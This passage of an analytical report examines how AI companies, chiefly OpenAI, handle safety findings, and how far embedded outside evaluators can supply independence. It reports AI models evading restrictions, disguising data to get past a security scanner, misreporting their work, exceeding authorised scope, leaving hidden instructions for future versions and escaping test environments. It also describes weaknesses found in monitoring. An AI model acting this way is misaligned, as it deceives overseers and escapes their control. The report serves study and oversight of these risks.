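Nobody seems to have run such an experiment at an AI company, so the direct evidence on how companies treat unwelcome findings comes from individual episodes. Most of the well-documented episodes happened at OpenAI. The accounts come mainly from OpenAI or from people in dispute with it, and few identify who made the decision.

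### Less time for testing

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later the Washington Post, relying largely on anonymous sources, reported that members of the safety team had felt pressed to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date the company's leaders had chosen. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that the tests took a single week, which was enough to complete them but not the best way to work. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams.

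The complaint in this account is that leaders set the release date first and testers had to fit their work in before it. Nobody in it claims that the tests found a serious danger and executives ignored it. But a fixed date can have much the same effect as arguing with evaluators about their findings, because testers who have only a week are less likely to find problems.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its own testers and outside groups days to do work that had once taken months. Testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers of o3, a later model, had less than a week. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

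The reply is partly convincing. A program can rerun thousands of questions overnight, so a shorter test may cover just as much of what evaluators already know to look for. But automation helps less with abilities nobody has thought of, and the tester's remark about GPT-4 suggests that some of those take people a long time to find. Calendar time is a poor measure of a test's quality, though a few days is probably too short for open-ended probing. Short testing periods continued after o3, and SecureBio had only four days with GPT-6 Astra in 2026.

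### A model that staff stopped using

OpenAI has also described a case in which it found a problem and stopped. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, discusses a model that can work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had deployed the model internally to a limited group, under monitoring, and it behaved in ways that the company's evaluations had not caught.

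In one test, OpenAI told the model to report its results only on an internal channel. The benchmark's instructions were to post results on a public site, and the model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions to post there. OpenAI quickly took the entry down, but other entrants had already seen it and later built on it. On another occasion, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its task. When a security scanner stopped it, it disguised what it was sending and told the user so.

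OpenAI paused internal access. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that checks whole sessions instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. On that basis it restored limited access.

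OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions it replayed, what share of the misbehaviour the monitor caught, or how long the pause lasted. It does describe some of the failures it considered minor. In one, the model searched through its user's computing resources and tried to get into other employees' resources, without a good reason. A stricter evaluator might have rated that above low severity. The post uses "we" for both the interpretation and the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the same people made both or whether the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) took part.

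The case supports close contact between evaluators and the staff who use the model. The evidence came from those staff, and evaluators without a connection to them would have learned of it late or not at all. OpenAI draws a similar lesson, that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a company should begin with limited use and be ready to stop. But in this case the company decided to deploy the model before it had the most important evidence.

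OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since it restored access several weeks earlier. The next day it announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The statements are consistent, because the first was about employees using a particular model and the second was about agents in a test. But anyone who had relied on the first would have been too confident in OpenAI's ability to contain its systems.

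### Releases that companies held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

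The Wall Street Journal reported the story first. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* cites the newspaper as reporting that OpenAI's researchers flagged the behaviour during testing. Jain explained the finding in public, but the reports don't name who cancelled the launch. OpenAI plans to keep the underlying system and train it further for later versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

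Of these cases, this is the best evidence that a safety finding can stop a release. OpenAI gave up a planned launch of a major product on the eve of its annual developer conference, the same day its rival Anthropic released a new model. OpenAI also gave specific reasons, some of them unflattering.

But the finding may have been easier to act on than most. Customers don't want a model that misreports its work or does things they never asked for, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to hold the model back. The company was also under unusual scrutiny. It had paused training of its most advanced models after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just called for slower development. Florida's attorney general was also asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks. With less scrutiny, OpenAI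 might have made a different decision about the same test results.

A company would face a harder test with a model that does exactly what customers ask but could help one of them cause a disaster. GPT-6 Astra was closer to such a model, and OpenAI released it after pausing some of the work on it.

Much less is known about Meta's delay of Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote on 15 September 2026 that the company had held Muse back for several months to focus on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls Muse an advanced AI model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo* (2026) calls it Meta's personal AI agent. Zuckerberg did not say what Meta's tests had found, who had interpreted them, or when Meta had originally planned to launch Muse.

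He cited the delay as an example of the strong incentives companies already have to be careful, which he argued let each company set a safe pace for itself. In his view, users will reject agents that don't do what they ask, and companies face liability for harm. The delay may well have happened as he described, but without a finding or an original launch date, outsiders can't tell a safety delay from an ordinary late product that also needed security work.

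### Three dismissals at OpenAI

By 1 October 2026 OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies, including the SAG, warning that the dismissals could make colleagues afraid to speak openly.

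The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the researchers' accounts. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the only reason given was how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

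Korbak believed OpenAI had really fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, which is one way to catch them misbehaving. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that, according to the researchers' letter, Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to preserve that ability and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reported that the three also denied being the source for a September article in The Information about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model.

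OpenAI's research leaders responded on 9 October with a statement, which Financial Express reprinted in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the company's investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns. They also said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising such concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. They did not describe the breach, explaining that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

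Both sides agree that the dispute was over how the researchers handled information, and Korbak and Balesni say it concerned their contact with outside safety groups. The two sides disagree about whether anyone broke a rule and why OpenAI acted. Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers may have broken a rule that managers would have overlooked in someone who complained less. To find out, an investigator would need the policies, the messages, and a record of how OpenAI had treated other employees who did the same thing.

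In April 2024, Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported an earlier case, in which OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on controlling future AI systems. Without knowing how many product staff OpenAI has dismissed for leaks, we can't infer much from this about whether it singles out safety researchers.

No public evidence connects the 2026 dismissals to a particular release. They matter here because of how the remaining staff may interpret them. Wang described the message as "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". An employee might conclude this even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because it hasn't explained what conduct it considers unacceptable. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. So far it has not done so,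 and in November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

### California's allegations

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it kept testing despite evidence that it could not contain its models. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's assurances about safety misled the public.

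The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief". No court has ruled on them, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for every violation.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and cooperated constructively with the attorney general's office. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports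 that METR told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. This gives some support to the claim that the problem is shared, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI took enough care.

The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped from the test environment. Ignoring the signs and missing them are different failures. If staff saw the signs and managers carried on regardless, safety staff lacked authority, and more independence might have helped. If nobody noticed, OpenAI needed better monitoring, and changing reporting lines would have done little. The state blames the culture of growth in either case, since a company in a hurry may also underinvest in monitoring. Internal messages in which somebody weighed a warning against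 a deadline would help show that the culture was to blame.

The state also criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards from its models during testing, which is a normal part of elicitation. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI tested such models in an environment they could escape from. In July the evaluation caused the harm, before any decision about a public release. Someone in the company therefore has to decide whether a test is safe to run, and evaluators eager to learn what a model can do may not be the best people to decide that alone.

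According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. That does not mean there were 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. A company that counts carefully will report more incidents than one that doesn't look, so the figure can't be used to judge whether OpenAI is more careless than its rivals. If disclosing incidents mainly helps prosecutors sue, other companies may prefer not to count them.

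But Bonta complains that OpenAI has disclosed too little. His office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's claim of constructive cooperation is hard to reconcile with that account, and only the two sides know exactly what OpenAI handed over.

In a June 2026 lawsuit over harm to ChatGPT's users, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI and Altman disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company.

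### Warnings that stay private

The table compares what outsiders know about each case.

| Case | Finding or complaint | Who interpreted it | Who decided | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2024 | One week for new tests | Preparedness staff | OpenAI's leaders set the launch date | Unnamed employees, with a company reply |
| Shortened testing, 2025 | Days for work that once took months | Testers inside and outside OpenAI | Not named | Unnamed testers, with a company reply |
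| Long-horizon model, 2026 | Evaded restrictions during internal use | OpenAI, with no team named | Not named | Company statement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | More deception, and actions beyond what users authorised | OpenAI's researchers and its head of safety systems | Not named | Press reports, with a named OpenAI official |
| Muse, 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Meta, with no individual named | Chief executive's post |
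| Dismissals, 2026 | OpenAI alleges mishandled information | OpenAI's internal investigation | Not named | Company statements and the researchers' letter and posts |
| California lawsuit, 2026 | State alleges unsafe testing and misleading assurances | Attorney general | No court ruling yet | Complaint, with a company reply |

None of these accounts includes a written finding by evaluators together with the recommendation and decision that followed. The favourable accounts come mostly from companies, which like to publicise delays that make them look responsible, and the unfavourable ones come from people unhappy enough to speak to a journalist or go to court.

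This makes it impossible to estimate how often companies overrule their evaluators. Suppose evaluators object to ten releases at each of two companies. The first company delays two releases and overrules the rest of the objections, while the second delays eight and overrules the rest. If each publicises two delays and no evaluator talks to the press, outsiders cannot tell the companies apart.

Releases that nobody questioned are even harder to interpret. The evaluators may have been satisfied for good reason, or they may have had too little time to find a problem. Someone may also have had doubts but decided not to write them down after seeing colleagues dismissed, in which case even the company's complete files would contain no warning.

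Interviews with employees could help, but outside assessors may not be free to publish what they hear. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models covertly work against their developers, is among the organisations that began assessments at OpenAI in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes its terms, which bar Apollo from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but readers might still not learn what the employee said.

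## Can outside evaluators working inside a company supply independence?

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models remotely. They were given access to a nearly finished version but saw little of how the company had trained the model or was using it. OpenAI has supported tests like this since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged them in areas including deception, laboratory planning and hacking. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also let a few outside evaluators, usually called embedded evaluators, work inside the company with some of employees' access.

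Sherman Kent similarly wanted intelligence analysts to belong to a separate organisation but stay in constant contact with the people they served. The independence of embedded evaluators depends heavily on who chooses them, what they may see and what they may publish.

### Why test from the inside?

Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version of a model will not be enough to assess scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. One reason is that models can recognise tests. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that a deceptive model could therefore look harmless during an evaluation and behave differently once deployed.

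Apollo therefore wants outsiders to assess the training run as well. They would look at intermediate versions of the model, its attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose a model starts hiding its failures from its grading program halfway through training. Staff notice and add a penalty, and tests of the finished model find no hidden failures. Someone who has only the finished model can't tell whether the penalty taught it to be honest or to hide its failures better. The model's reasoning before and after the penalty was added might show which.

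OpenAI has published one finding of this kind. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An outsider who tested only the finished model might never have found this.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader point that much of the risk depends on how a company uses its own models. A remote evaluator can measure how well a model hacks, but can't easily check whether the company's monitors would catch it hacking or whether anyone reads the alerts. Evaluators inside the company can examine these systems on secure devices and follow up on anything unexpected.

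The paper also covers the drawbacks. Evaluators may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work, or misconduct that the company would rather keep quiet, and they take up employees' time. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production, where the law gives them a right of entry. An AI company, however, invites its evaluators and can decide how much to show them.

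### The first pilots

The first embedded assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities nobody had known about.

Two more exercises followed at OpenAI that summer. In one, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack. They first had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More time on site would have helped, but three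 people probably still could not have read everything themselves.

The other exercise ran from 21 July to 11 August and tested how OpenAI monitors its own agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. The researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

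OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted, though they had been able to in some earlier evaluations. They said they expected more transparency in future.

This went well as a trial of access, because in three weeks two people found problems that OpenAI's staff had missed. The publication terms were much worse. There was a good reason to keep the summary short, since detailed descriptions of weak monitoring could help an attacker or a misbehaving model. But readers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had removed anything, or why. In Milgrom's model of disclosure, people can draw conclusions from silence only if they know that something is missing.

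### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He said outsiders need them to verify that companies follow their own safety practices, and he promised an ongoing arrangement. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

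Neither pledge specified which employee's access the evaluators should match, and a new engineer sees far less than a head of research. Charnock and colleagues suggest matching the access of staff who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. In October, METR similarly asked for the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying the same questions would typically have.

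By late November, Anthropic did not appear to have published terms for its ongoing arrangement or named the evaluators. The March pilot, which took place before the pledge, is still the best evidence of what the arrangement allows. OpenAI has attracted most of the criticism since September, partly because it has published its terms.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo and METR already evaluated AI models. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how models behave, and Goodfire is a company that specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

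Apollo is sending six researchers to OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims, which Mowshowitz quotes: that training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can question intermediate versions of models and see training data, attempts and rewards, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable.

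METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR chooses what to investigate within that run. The two organisations have also tentatively agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitors.

Starting in early December, Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one otherwise available only to OpenAI's employees, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They will also see selected tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's safety case documents.

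Goodfire's researchers will study models during training and help OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour. The "primary audience" for their findings is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but Goodfire will also publish some findings.

The table compares the terms. The information on payment for Apollo, Goodfire and METR comes from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

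| Organisation | Scope | Access to staff | Payment | Control of publication | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | OpenAI pays | Apollo writes two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence | The public; OpenAI's board committee can see the full reports |
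| METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; later, perhaps, OpenAI's monitors | Unclear | No fee; may accept computing credits | METR can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information | The public; OpenAI's board committee can see the full reports |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Unclear | No fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on internal-only models | OpenAI and the public; the board committee gets the full findings |
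| Goodfire | Monitoring and correcting models during training | Unclear | OpenAI pays | Goodfire will publish some findings | OpenAI's researchers |

Mother Jones mentions that Transluce gets access to researchers whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Transluce doesn't list interviews among its terms, but it says OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part.

All four assessments concern how models behave and how well OpenAI supervises them. None measures capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. OpenAI's staff still run capability tests, with help from outsiders such as SecureBio. So the new agreements give outsiders little extra insight into the capability evaluations OpenAI uses to make its threshold determinations.

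### What Apollo may publish

Apollo has different rules for documents and conversations. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, which is already an improvement on the summer pilot.

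The same fact can be both confidential and embarrassing. Suppose Apollo finds that a monitor misses 30% of a certain kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI could truthfully say that publishing the number would help attackers, and it would also be glad to keep it private. Apollo could still report that the monitor has a serious weakness, but readers would have to trust Apollo's judgement of how serious it is.

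Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, called an attestation, for anything employees tell it that it can't establish independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that staff had switched off a monitor for two days to speed up a training run, Apollo would need an attestation unless it could find the gap in the logs.

A fair argument for this rule is that engineers may misremember or repeat office gossip, and a company has good reason not to want that in an evaluator's published report. The rule also makes evaluators look for better evidence. It works less well for pressure on the company's own testers, which often leaves no record. If a manager told a tester in a meeting to stop looking for problems, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI confirmed it or someone had written it down.

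Apollo would find it harder to hear such a story because of the limits on whom it may talk to. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Such an employee therefore couldn't complain to them about a manager without the company knowing. Few are likely to try so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over information.

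### A study of release decisions

Infobae reports that in 2027 Transluce also plans to study how OpenAI uses its safety test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. This would be the most direct outside study so far of the step between evaluation and deployment. Transluce itself has announced only that it and OpenAI intend to assess the alignment tests more fully in early 2027, with broader access, and that they have not finalised the details.

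A useful study would take individual results and compare what the testers wrote with what the Safety Advisory Group concluded and recommended, and with what the chief executive decided.

One of the current terms would badly damage such a study. Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use, and any model OpenAI decides not to release stays in that category. Suppose the tests raise serious concerns about ten models, and OpenAI releases seven and holds back three. Transluce could publish only the results for the seven, so readers might conclude that bad results never stop a launch, and they could not learn what made the other three different. The rule would also keep evidence favourable to OpenAI from the public, which gives the company its own reason to relax it.

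A study limited to alignment tests would show how OpenAI responds when a model deceives people, but not how it responds when a model can help with a biological weapon. A finding about weapons would better test whether evaluators' results can outweigh the company's interest in a launch, since customers don't want a deceptive model anyway.

### How the terms compare with the Forum's conditions

Two months before OpenAI announced its agreements, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what it thought credible embedding required. The letter has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the head of Transluce, Jacob Steinhardt. It calls for meaningfully independent evaluators, several organisations with different expertise, transparency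 about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and the same access as the company's highly privileged employees.

OpenAI does fairly well on the number of organisations, since it chose four with different specialities. It also does well on the prompt and unfiltered communication that the Forum wants assessors to have with a company's board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can read the full reports and talk to the assessors, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee.

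The terms fall clearly short on access, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. The redaction rules are also looser than the Forum's, which would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Transluce's agreement lets OpenAI request the redaction of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover almost anything inside a company. Transluce will at least publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

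The Forum also wants protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Transluce lists no such protection among its terms. It takes no payment from OpenAI, but it could still lose its access.

Independence is harder to judge. The Forum does not forbid payment, but it rules out payment that depends on the findings and says evaluators should have no other significant business with the company. Under its own conflict-of-interest norms, Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it, and refuses work that would misrepresent its results. These norms would keep a researcher who owned OpenAI stock off the project, but they don't remove Apollo's own interest in getting another contract, which all six of its researchers at OpenAI share.

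Goodfire fits the Forum's idea of an independent evaluator least well. OpenAI pays it, and its work mainly serves OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. He thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work and is glad OpenAI is getting the help. That seems right. Goodfire may make the models safer, but its agreement provides little independent check on OpenAI.

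OpenAI also picked all four organisations and pays two of them, much as the factories in Gujarat hired their own auditors. The Forum's conditions would only partly change this, because the company would still choose the evaluator.

### Is this employee-like access?

OpenAI's critics mostly say that outside evaluators working inside a company cannot supply independence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She said conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging tool where employees discuss their work.

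Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, said the company wanted to retreat quietly from Altman's promise, which he called an "awkward overpromise". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright, argues that an investigation can't be truly independent if OpenAI has the final say on much of what it covers. The magazine also points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October.

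OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and can use a formal process to get statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

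The point about standards is only partly true, because the Forum had published its conditions and some evaluators had already adopted a related standard, AEF-1. But nobody has much experience applying such standards inside an AI company. OpenAI also has real secrets to protect. According to CNA, AI companies worry that evaluators will take information to rivals. A company-wide messaging system also holds private and commercial information that no evaluator needs. OpenAI could partly address this concern by letting evaluators search the channels used by the teams they are assessing.

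How much the limits matter depends on what the evaluators are checking. To test whether a monitor detects a particular kind of misbehaviour, they need the monitor, examples of the misbehaviour and somebody who can explain the code, so an approved list of employees may be enough. To find out whether staff have stopped reading the monitor's alerts, they need to talk to people the company didn't pick. Altman suggested in his pledge that outsiders could do both kinds of work, but the November terms are much better suited to the first. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary agreements but concludes that they don't fulfil the pledge. OpenAI links them to its less demanding commitments under the White House Accord.

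### What outsiders add when the company decides

None of this changes who interprets OpenAI's own evaluations or who makes the deployment decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessments can complement but not replace a company's internal safety processes and governance. It says internal teams know their systems best, while outsiders bring independent methods, specialised skills and a fresh perspective.

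The pilots support the claim that outsiders bring a fresh look. They found weaknesses at both companies, and each company had an interest in fixing them. But evaluators need independence most when a company would rather not hear the result, and these findings were the easiest kind to act on, because improving a monitor rarely forces a company to give up a launch.

For results like that, the evaluators' access to the board may matter more than their public reports. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversees release decisions, but until now it has depended mainly on what management told it. If an executive assures the committee that a model's monitoring works, a member can now ask METR or Transluce, whose staff have no careers at OpenAI to protect. But the committee has to ask in time. Transluce's first visit will last until about mid-January, and its terms don't require OpenAI to delay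 any release until the visit ends. If OpenAI launched a model at Christmas, the committee might learn in February that the alignment tests behind the decision were poor.

Charnock and colleagues recommend ways to make evaluators' findings harder to ignore. Evaluators would work inside the company continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A senior employee would be formally accountable for the company's response, and serious or unresolved problems would go to the board. The company would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt and report on its progress. If the board and the company failed to deal with a particularly serious problem, the evaluators could eventually take it to a government body.

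Under these rules the company could still reject what the evaluators told it, but it would have to do so in writing, and the evaluators would still be there to see what happened next. In the summer pilot, by contrast, OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses in its monitoring, and METR and Redwood published their summary without having checked the fixes.

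## Which internal structures could protect assessments, and should evaluators have a veto?

Outside evaluators spend a few weeks or months in a company, but its own staff still run most of the tests. How honestly those staff can report depends partly on how the company is organised. Several other fields decided where to put their assessors long before AI companies did, and they reached different conclusions.

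### Chemicals and food

Around 1980, American industry groups and some members of Congress wanted independent scientists, instead of the regulatory agencies, to judge whether a chemical causes cancer. Congress asked for a study of the idea. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), distinguished risk assessment, which describes how a hazard affects people's health, from risk management, which weighs that finding against engineering, economic, social and political concerns to decide what to do. It recommended that agencies keep the two clearly distinct in their thinking and documents, but it advised against moving assessment to a separate organisation.

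Its main reason was that the basic problem was how little scientists knew about the chemicals, and giving them a different employer would not change that.

The committee also thought that separate organisations would not separate science from policy. Scientists often have to choose a mathematical model to infer the effects of a low dose from those of a high dose. Choosing the more cautious model is partly a policy decision, as is choosing a harness for an AI test. If the assessors moved to a separate organisation, that organisation would make these choices and have to answer for them politically.

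In the chapter *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, the committee described practical problems with putting assessors and regulators in separate organisations. Regulators keep thinking of new options and asking how each would affect the risk, which is harder when the assessors work elsewhere. Assessors who set their own agenda may also study a chemical that nobody plans to regulate yet. And the agency would still need its own scientists to interpret the results. The committee had seen some of these problems where the two groups were already separate.

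The committee compared agencies with different degrees of separation and found that no structure clearly produced better assessments. This is weak evidence against separation, because the agencies differed in many other ways and the committee relied heavily on its members' experience. One case suggests that small teams may find separation impractical. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration tried to have one office assess carcinogens and another draft the rules, but it had so few staff that the same people did both.

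The committee wanted agencies to leave the assessors where they were, but to write down each assessment and the reasons for the choices in it, and have independent scientists review it. It also wanted guidelines that settled recurring choices in advance but allowed for unusual evidence. Those guidelines have the same purpose as an AI company's preset thresholds.

The European Union assigned food risk assessment and regulatory decisions to separate organisations after food scandals that included BSE ("mad cow disease"), which people can catch from infected beef. The DTU National Food Institute's *The European Food Safety Authority EFSA* explains that the scandals had shown that responsibility for assessing a risk should be separate from responsibility for dealing with the crisis. The European Commission's *White Paper on Food Safety* (2000) proposed a new authority, which the EU set up in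 2002. The authority gives scientific opinions, while the Commission and national governments decide what to allow. The EU funds the authority, but it works independently of the EU's other institutions.

Supporters also argued that the split would make scientific advice more independent while keeping legislation democratically accountable, according to the Irish Times' *EU hopes safety body will clean up food industry*. But the separation was never complete. The European Parliament (2000) called for it but accepted that the authority could make recommendations to the people who manage risk. Britain's government supported the authority but worried that the plan did too little to integrate assessment, management and communication, according to *European Food Authority* (2000). In his foreword to François Lafond's study of the reform, former Commission president Jacques Delors asked whether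 drawing a clear line between scientific advice and political decisions removed the need for further thought.

The American committee wanted better assessments from limited data, whereas the EU also had to restore public trust in its food. AI companies have both problems, because their tests leave a lot uncertain and outsiders have reason to doubt what they report, so they can't settle the question by following either precedent.

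### Spacecraft and weapons

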